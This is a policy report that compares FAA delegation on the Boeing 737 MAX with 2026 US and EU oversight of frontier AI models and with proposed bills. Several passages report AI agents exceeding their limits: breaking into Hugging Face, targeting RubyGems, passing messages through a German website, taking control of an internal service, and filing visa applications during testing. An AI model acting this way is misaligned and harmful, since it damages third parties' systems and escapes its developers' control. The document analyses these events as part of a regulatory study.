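In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance was based on pilots responding within four seconds. Boeing never told the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to.

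The following year, a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. One wrote that emphasising its newness might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to call it MCAS inside the company but to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan. Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. That training would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines.

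Boeing denies hiding MCAS, and says it repeatedly told the FAA about the system by name and described it as new. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that the FAA received some of this information. But Boeing gave different groups at the agency different pieces, and few people could see how the whole system worked. The international panel thought that FAA specialists with the full details would probably have demanded a closer examination, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise the nose.

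The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated that review to Boeing. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers did not. In March 2016 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A Boeing representative raised concerns inside the company about faulty sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation, but did not pass them on to the FAA.

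Boeing admitted in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.

Ignorance explains the FAA's mistake on MCAS better than regulatory capture does. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash. The House committee's Democratic staff blamed capture in their report, and there was some evidence of it elsewhere in the FAA's work. Its managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's defences against lightning.

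### Two crashes and a late grounding

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had faced the same problem the day before and regained control by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor. They did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know what had worked.

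On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive on how to respond if the stabiliser pushed the nose down, but the directive did not mention MCAS. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

On 10 March 2019 MCAS responded to another false sensor reading, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for this delay than for the original approval, because by December 2018 the FAA knew about MCAS and had estimated the danger. It did not need anyone else's permission to ground the aircraft.

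The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States, during which regulators found further safety problems. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited how far it could move the stabiliser, and the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots.

### The reform law of 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves the manufacturer's employees who will act on its behalf, and the company may not interfere with their work. The agency must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features.

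These provisions address specific failures on the MAX, but they depend on the FAA having enough engineers to use them. Two months after the law passed, the inspector general said the agency's guidance and procedures still had weaknesses (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The FAA had not yet established thorough oversight of Boeing's representatives and was still short of engineers (Insurance Journal, 2021, *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog*).

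The law required airliners certified after December 2022 to have a more modern system for alerting pilots to faults. Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10 by then. At Boeing's request, Congress exempted both, on condition that the company make other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

### The door plug and the production cap

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing workers had removed the panel to repair nearby rivets and put it back without four bolts. The design was sound, so a stricter review for the type certificate would not have prevented the accident.

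Having the FAA do the final inspection did not prevent the accident either. The agency had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so it had cleared this aircraft for service itself. Interior panels hid where the bolts should have been. To catch the missing bolts, an inspector would have had to check the repair while it was happening, or notice that Boeing had no record of removing the door plug.

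The FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, a far stronger penalty than the $12 million Boeing initially paid under its 2015 settlement over repeated safety and quality failures. Boeing had made more than $80 billion in gross profit in the years when most of those violations occurred. Airlines pay much of an aircraft's price on delivery, so the cap reduced Boeing's income every month until the FAA was satisfied.

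By summer 2026 the FAA had raised the production limit to 47 a month, Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. Boeing then took longer than it expected to produce reliably at that rate. It now plans to reach 52 a month in the second half of 2027, according to Centre for Aviation's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026). Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that a new assembly line must pass an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft.

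### Delegation in 2025 and 2026

The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years in May 2025. In September it let the company issue some airworthiness certificates again for the MAX and the 787, a larger airliner for which Boeing had lost this right in 2022 over production faults. The FAA and Boeing issued the certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months in which the two had comparable findings, the FAA (2026) returned the task to Boeing in full from 20 July 2026. It said its inspectors would spend more time looking for problems earlier in production.

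Alternating weeks between Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's was a sensible way to test whether Boeing's were more lenient. But the FAA's announcement included no figures, and Boeing's inspectors knew the agency was comparing results. The two sets of inspectors could also agree because both missed the same hidden defects. Moving FAA staff to earlier stages is a reasonable response to the door-plug accident, provided the agency does not cut their numbers once Boeing takes over the final check.

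The FAA retained more of the design work on the newest versions of the MAX. When it approved the MAX 7 in August, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and how pilots interact with the aircraft. It approved the MAX 10 on 20 October. Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) described the MAX 10 as the first commercial aircraft to fully meet the 2020 law, although Congress had amended the law by then.

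Both approvals took almost a decade, partly because Boeing had to redesign an engine anti-ice system that could overheat. The MAX 10's delay held up 1,555 orders, more than 30% of Boeing's undelivered MAX aircraft, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026). The Transportation Secretary, whose department includes the FAA, presented the approval at Boeing's factory and called it a major win for American manufacturing.

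The FAA had paused certification in late September because of a software fault, then decided that the fault was not a safety concern and that Boeing did not have to fix it before certification. Some airlines had reportedly said they would refuse aircraft with the affected software, according to Asianet Newsable's *FAA Clears Boeing’s MAX 10 After Long Wait*. Airlines have their own engineers and pilots, so they can sometimes insist on more than the regulator requires. They could not do this with MCAS, because Boeing had kept it out of the manuals.

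### How much certification contributed to safer flying

Flying became much safer while the FAA was delegating. The agency calculated in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death. These figures exclude the MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. They also predate the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people.

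Certification probably deserves some of the credit. It requires critical systems to have backups, and directives spread the lessons of one accident to every aircraft of the same type. But pilot training, air traffic control, maintenance and engine reliability also improved, as did devices that warn pilots of high ground or other aircraft. The FAA has attributed an 83% cut in the risk of death between 1998 and 2008 to a voluntary safety programme with industry, together with new aircraft and regulations, but did not say how much each contributed. Researchers can't easily separate these effects because there are no uncertified airliners to compare against.

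The good record is also little evidence about the newer form of delegation, because airliners stay in service for decades and most of those flying in the 2010s had designs that the FAA approved before the 2005 programme was fully in force. It is better evidence for the older system, in which the FAA chose each representative and dealt with them directly.

### An agency that knows less than the manufacturer

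The FAA's lack of knowledge did the most damage when the agency decided what to examine. Boeing presented MCAS as a modest change to an existing system, so the FAA gave it little attention and could not tell that the description was misleading. More engineers would have helped, but they would still have had to choose where to look. A regulator can make that choice more safely when the company must hand over bad test results and its employees can speak to the regulator directly. The regulator can also examine a random sample of the features that the company calls minor. An FAA-style agency for AI, which Anthropic has called for, would need similar protections against a developer that described a new training method as a small change to an old one.

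The case against delegation itself is less clear. FAA inspectors cleared the Alaska Airlines aircraft without noticing the missing bolts, and the agency could not match the manufacturers' expertise across every part of an airliner. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated only Boeing's use of the delegation programme, although other manufacturers also approve most of their own work. Comparing their records with Boeing's would help show whether the failures came from delegation in general or from how Boeing and the FAA practised it.

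## United States government review of frontier models in 2026

Congress gave the FAA the power it used to ground the 737 MAX, but no American statute gives an agency similar power over frontier models. In June 2026 the government nevertheless took Anthropic's newest models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold back most of the launch of GPT-5.6, while describing its review of new models as voluntary.

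### Testing by invitation

CAISI, the office that tests frontier models, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, and officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards.

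CAISI sees unreleased American models because developers agree to show them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, which let the office test their major models before and after release. These agreements give the government only the powers the developer has consented to. CAISI chooses its tests, but the developer decides what to do about the results, so the review delays a release only if the developer chooses to wait.

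No law establishes CAISI, so a later administration could close it. A draft House bill in June 2026 would have made it permanent and authorised $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Under the draft, CAISI would evaluate models and write voluntary guidelines, but a developer could still release a model that did badly in its evaluation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports making CAISI permanent but wants it to concentrate on standards.

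### The order and the suspension of Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, asking developers to give the government early access to their models for review. According to the order, its section on this review did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

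Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, including Fable 5, and the public lost access to them. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls this a stark contradiction of the order. But the clause limited only what one section of the order authorised, not the Commerce Department's existing powers, such as export control. The administration could therefore defend its action as lawful under the order. Still, a developer that read the clause as a promise not to interfere with releases would have been badly misled.

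Export controls restrict what a company may supply to foreign countries and foreign nationals. An online AI service has many foreign users and no quick way to separate them from American ones, which is probably why an export control ended access for everyone.

The Center for American Progress attributes the decision to the Commerce Department but does not identify the official who made it or any test the models failed. Anthropic spent about two and a half weeks negotiating the models' return.

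### The request to OpenAI and the August framework

On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, whose identities it shared with the government. It said it did so at the government's request. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

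OpenAI's 12-day delay was about a quarter of the median 49-day lead on Epoch AI's index, and Anthropic's delay of two and a half weeks was more than a third. OpenAI's delay probably did less harm than one would expect from its length, because its partners could use the model in the meantime.

The government used no legal power against OpenAI and published no standard for GPT-5.6 to meet. In its statements, OpenAI referred only to the US government and did not name the official who made the request or the one who withdrew it.

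Three days after the reported go-ahead, OpenAI's agents, some of them running a test version of GPT-5.6 Sol, began breaking into Hugging Face. The break-in is weak evidence that the government was wrong to clear the public version, because that version had more safeguards.

In early August the administration reportedly completed the last task in the order, a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". It declined to publish the text, and several senators wrote to ask for details.

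| | Legal power | Standard | Who decided | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | The developer's consent | CAISI's own tests | The developer | None unless the developer waits |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | The president's authority over federal agencies | No approval required | The developer | None |
| Mythos and Fable 5, from 12 June | Export controls | None published | The Commerce Department | About two and a half weeks |
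| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | None; OpenAI agreed to a request | None published | "The U.S. government", according to OpenAI | 12 days of limited access |
| August framework | None; participation is voluntary | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unknown |

### Whether this amounted to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that these steps together created a licensing system in which the president decides what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when companies may release them. OpenAI may have agreed to the government's request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

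The administration says developers take part by choice. Its order disclaims licensing, and Jay Clayton, who has led its AI policy since October, says he wants the government to be informed without "holding people back". The details partly support this account. The controls on Anthropic had legal force, but they came after the public had access, so they were closer to grounding an aircraft than to licensing one. The request to OpenAI came before the full release, but OpenAI could legally have refused it.

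However, the action against Anthropic made the request to OpenAI much harder to refuse. The effect on OpenAI was close to that of a licensing agency delaying its approval. The two cases show that the government can hold up a release, but they are weak evidence of a standing system, because they happened within a month and nobody has tested what happens to a developer that declines. If a developer declined, released its model and suffered no consequences, the licensing claim would look much weaker.

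A licensing law would also normally give companies a published standard, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal, none of which Anthropic or OpenAI got. In these respects the summer's arrangement was worse for developers than licensing.

It also left more room for abuse. The Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over the department's attempt to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could use secret decisions to punish a company it dislikes or give one political party early access to a model. The Center's examples are hypothetical, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But outsiders can't confirm or rule out a political motive while the reasons are secret. The Center proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, subject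 to disclosure and review by the courts.

### Proposals for a government gate

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed an FAA-style agency that could block a model's release. Its job would be to understand the models, and it would turn interventions like those in June into regular government decisions. Creating it would require an act of Congress.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would put the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, in charge of testing advanced AI systems. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. As introduced, the bill would require developers to take part in the department's programme before deploying an advanced system, but would not require a particular test result. Developers that deployed without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

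Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a much stricter system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). AI companies would need a federal charter, renewed every ten years. High-risk systems would go through tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. Companies worth $1 billion or more would also need approval from Congress. Requiring congressional approval would make the decision more public than it was in June, though it might be no less political.

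The AI Kill Switch Act addresses the response to AI incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would therefore probably not have applied to the break-in that prompted it.

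### Private verifiers with government licences

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would leave most of the checking to private companies or non-profits called independent verification organisations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, rather than CAISI, would license these organisations.

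The duties would depend on a developer's size, and each tier would add to the one below it.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Register; publish a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
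| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier |

The count of operations would include later reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Large developers would have to register to develop or operate a frontier model, but registration would only require a fee and disclosure of owners and contacts, not approval of the model.

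The yearly auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, as in Google's plan for FARO. The licensed verifier would have the harder job of judging whether the framework and the developer's precautions were adequate. The verifier would also cover models that the developer used only internally.

The precautions would have to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk to count as adequate. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident would have to involve help with weapons, an autonomous cyberattack or other serious crime, or a model evading control. It is odd to ask a private verifier to weigh benefits against this risk. Its staff may be good at testing whether a model helps someone make a biological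 weapon, but they have no special knowledge of how much the model will contribute to medicine or economic growth. If the forecast of benefits were optimistic enough, the verifier could judge the precautions adequate despite a very large risk.

An applicant for a licence would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if those methods became obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if models the verifier had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had pointed out the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this approach, argues that competing verifiers can keep up with the technology better than detailed statutory rules can.

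Verifiers would report at least every six months. The Under Secretary and the developer would receive each report at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether the plan was good enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

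Public officials would enforce the bill. The US attorney general could sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation per day if it refused to give its verifier access or misled the Under Secretary. State attorneys general could also sue if they opted in. But a verifier could not delay a release, and the July text has no express penalty for a developer that openly reports it will do less than its verifier recommended. Fathom supports the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies close such gaps before a catastrophe was imminent.

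The bigger weakness is that each developer would hire its own verifier. Only a handful of companies are large enough to need one, so a verifier that lost a single client might lose much of its income. Verifiers could compete to be the least demanding. Unlike the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, they would not work for the company they examined, but they would still depend on its money.

The FRONTIER Act has some protection against this. The Under Secretary would write conflict-of-interest rules and could order a new assessment to check a verifier's findings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because licensed verifiers would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious physical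 injury. The system would therefore depend mainly on the Under Secretary being willing to revoke licences, and revoking one would be difficult if there were only two or three verifiers.

The scheme would also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing developers would have a year after the first suitable licence was issued to hire a verifier. The first report could easily arrive two years after the bill became law.

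### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a separate power to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making new findings. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

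No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. That would rule out some uses of export controls like the one in June. But an administration could probably still use export controls if it gave a different main reason, such as keeping a technology from a foreign military.

Courts would not be able to review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary had issued a final one. A suspension as short as Fable 5's could begin and end within the provisional period, so a non-constitutional challenge might never be heard. Anthropic would still have been in a better position than it was in June, because the Secretary would have had to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, notify Congress within three days, and decide any appeal to the department within 30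 days.

The power over internal use could matter in a case like Hugging Face, but the Secretary would first have to learn of the problem. Developers would have to report "loss of control" of a model, a phrase the FRONTIER Act does not define. OpenAI might have argued that the term didn't apply on 5 July, when responders found agents in control of an internal service. Even with a report, the Secretary might have struggled to show an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

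### State laws

California's SB 53 covers models above the same computing threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers, but it does not require an independent audit. Illinois was the first state to require one. From 2028, its law will require a yearly audit of whether developers are complying with their safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast. That audit is closer to the yearly audit in the federal bill than to the work of a licensed verifier.

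As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, including stricter ones, although state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

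On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, roughly the power Fathom had found missing. The full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Existing laws and the next Congress

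The administration has so far preferred to rely on existing laws. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC, said on 30 September that consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harms from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Four days later Trump put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that will recommend how the government should respond to AI.

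The Super Intelligence Force's charter calls for a stronger federal response under existing legal powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The group held its first official meeting on 15 October and did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan's (2026) *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. Its own recommendations are due by about 12 February 2027.

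Two days after that meeting, Clayton went somewhat further, citing an incident at Anthropic as a reason to consider compulsory incident reporting. The company's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI systems that hack websites, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) noted that in November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and work with Clayton's group.

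Existing law can punish a developer after its agents have broken into someone's systems, but it is less useful beforehand. A product-liability case usually needs someone who has suffered harm, and prosecutors can't investigate an incident they don't know about. Compulsory reporting would help prosecutors learn of incidents, but requiring it for every serious incident would probably take a new law.

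Congress has moved slowly. The House Science Committee approved the bill to make CAISI permanent on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee had approved eleven bills from the same package by the end of the summer, but Saxena reported on 17 September that none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By 1 December Trahan was considering advancing her revised version without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

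Democrats will control both chambers in that Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill backed by every Democrat would still need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, doubts that a strong standalone AI law could win that many votes but thinks narrower measures might, including whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reporting. Incident reporting may have the best chance because Clayton is already considering it.

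## The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the duties that the EU's AI Act of 2024 places on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their products. These duties include incident reporting, which has been compulsory since August 2025. They apply to any company that sells such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

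The AI Office is a government regulator, but it does not issue licences, so a developer does not need its approval to train or release a model. The Office can ask questions, examine the model, order changes and fine the company, but it has had these powers only since 2 August 2026.

### The threshold and the duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger that the most capable models could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and in Google's plan for FARO.

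A developer whose model meets the threshold for systemic risk can argue that it is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Publishing a model under an open licence removes some paperwork for ordinary models but none for those with systemic risk, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

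The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they usually know before training ends, and the Commission can learn of a large model before it is finished. But the developer does not have to stop and wait for an answer.

Article 55 of the Act requires the developer to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and the computers that hold it. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply.

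### Who wrote the standards

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of that detail. Independent experts chosen by the AI Office wrote it in several drafts, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. Developers also met separately with the drafters, which some campaigners thought gave the developers too much influence.

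The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. A developer that signs this chapter must write a safety framework and assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It must normally also bring in independent outside evaluators. Around the time of release, it sends the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. This report is similar to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

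Signatories also promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is the closest thing to a gate in the European system, and the developer controls it. The Office can challenge the judgement later, but the developer does not need its agreement to release the model.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories that August.

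Refusing to sign the Code does not remove any legal duty. Meta still has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has said that companies outside the Code can expect more questions. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But a company that stays out has not promised to follow the Code's specific procedures, so the Office would have to show that the company's own methods fall short of the Act, which is much vaguer.

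### From a question to a recall

The AI Office's powers range from a letter to a ban on sales.

| Power | When the Office can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Before or after release, if the Act covers the model | The company writes the answers |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | When the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | The Office needs access and skilled testers |
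| Order to comply or reduce risk (Article 93) | When needed for compliance, or when an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk | The company may offer commitments instead |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Mainly once the model is on the EU market | It does not stop use elsewhere |
| Fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

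A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Office can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access for an evaluation.

The first step is fairly gentle. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the August 2026 requests were headed "Simple request for information". If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it does not answer that one, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

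Evaluations could reveal much more, because the Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to examine it. This access would reduce the problem the FAA had with MCAS, which was that Boeing decided how to describe the system. The Office still has to know enough to ask for the right model and tests.

### Models still in testing

The hardest legal question is whether these powers cover a model that the company has not put on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say this leaves Europeans "unprotected" during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have made a similar argument about the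 Hugging Face case.

The Commission disagrees. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier has said that the law applies from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's market.

The text partly supports both sides. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, which would make little sense if development were wholly exempt. But this duty falls on the provider of a model that reaches the market. The Commission's position is therefore much stronger for a model that the developer eventually sells than for one it never intends to sell.

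The test version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model both took part in the attack on Hugging Face, with the research model behind most of it. Commission guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as a single model, so the test version would probably count as part of a product, though the research model might not. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident but that future ones may not be reportable. No court has ruled on these questions.

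The Act covers internal use only in part. According to its preamble, the duties do not apply to a model that a developer uses purely for internal work, if that work is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A model that sorts the company's own files would be exempt, but one that writes most of the code for the company's next product might not be. Developers increasingly use their models to write product code.

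Even if the duties apply before release, withdrawing a model from sale has no effect if it is not yet on sale. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a product enters the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin added that a company could say it had shut down one model and switched to another. He suggested that regulators spell out which precautions they could require, such as cutting off internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

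### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first requests in the last week of August 2026. Mätzler dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported them on 26 August. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that more than 30 companies had received requests but declined to name them, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*.

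Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later said that about 20 companies were sent letters asking about copyright and training data, and that the roughly ten companies with the most advanced models were asked about security, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Chinese companies were among the recipients.

The security questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model after release. The Office enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an earlier workshop the Office held on how qualified and independent evaluators need to be.

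Incident reporting had a mixed start. OpenAI told the Office about the Hugging Face attack. But in September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, a software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had not reported this. OpenAI also had not reported that its agents had used a German-language website as a message board.

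Soares says the Act required the RubyGems report, but this is uncertain because the Act defines a serious incident by results such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI says its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had looked for security flaws to exploit. If developers can leave out near-accidents like this, the Office will miss useful early warnings. A report in May could have alerted regulators several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, although the Office could not yet have enforced anything.

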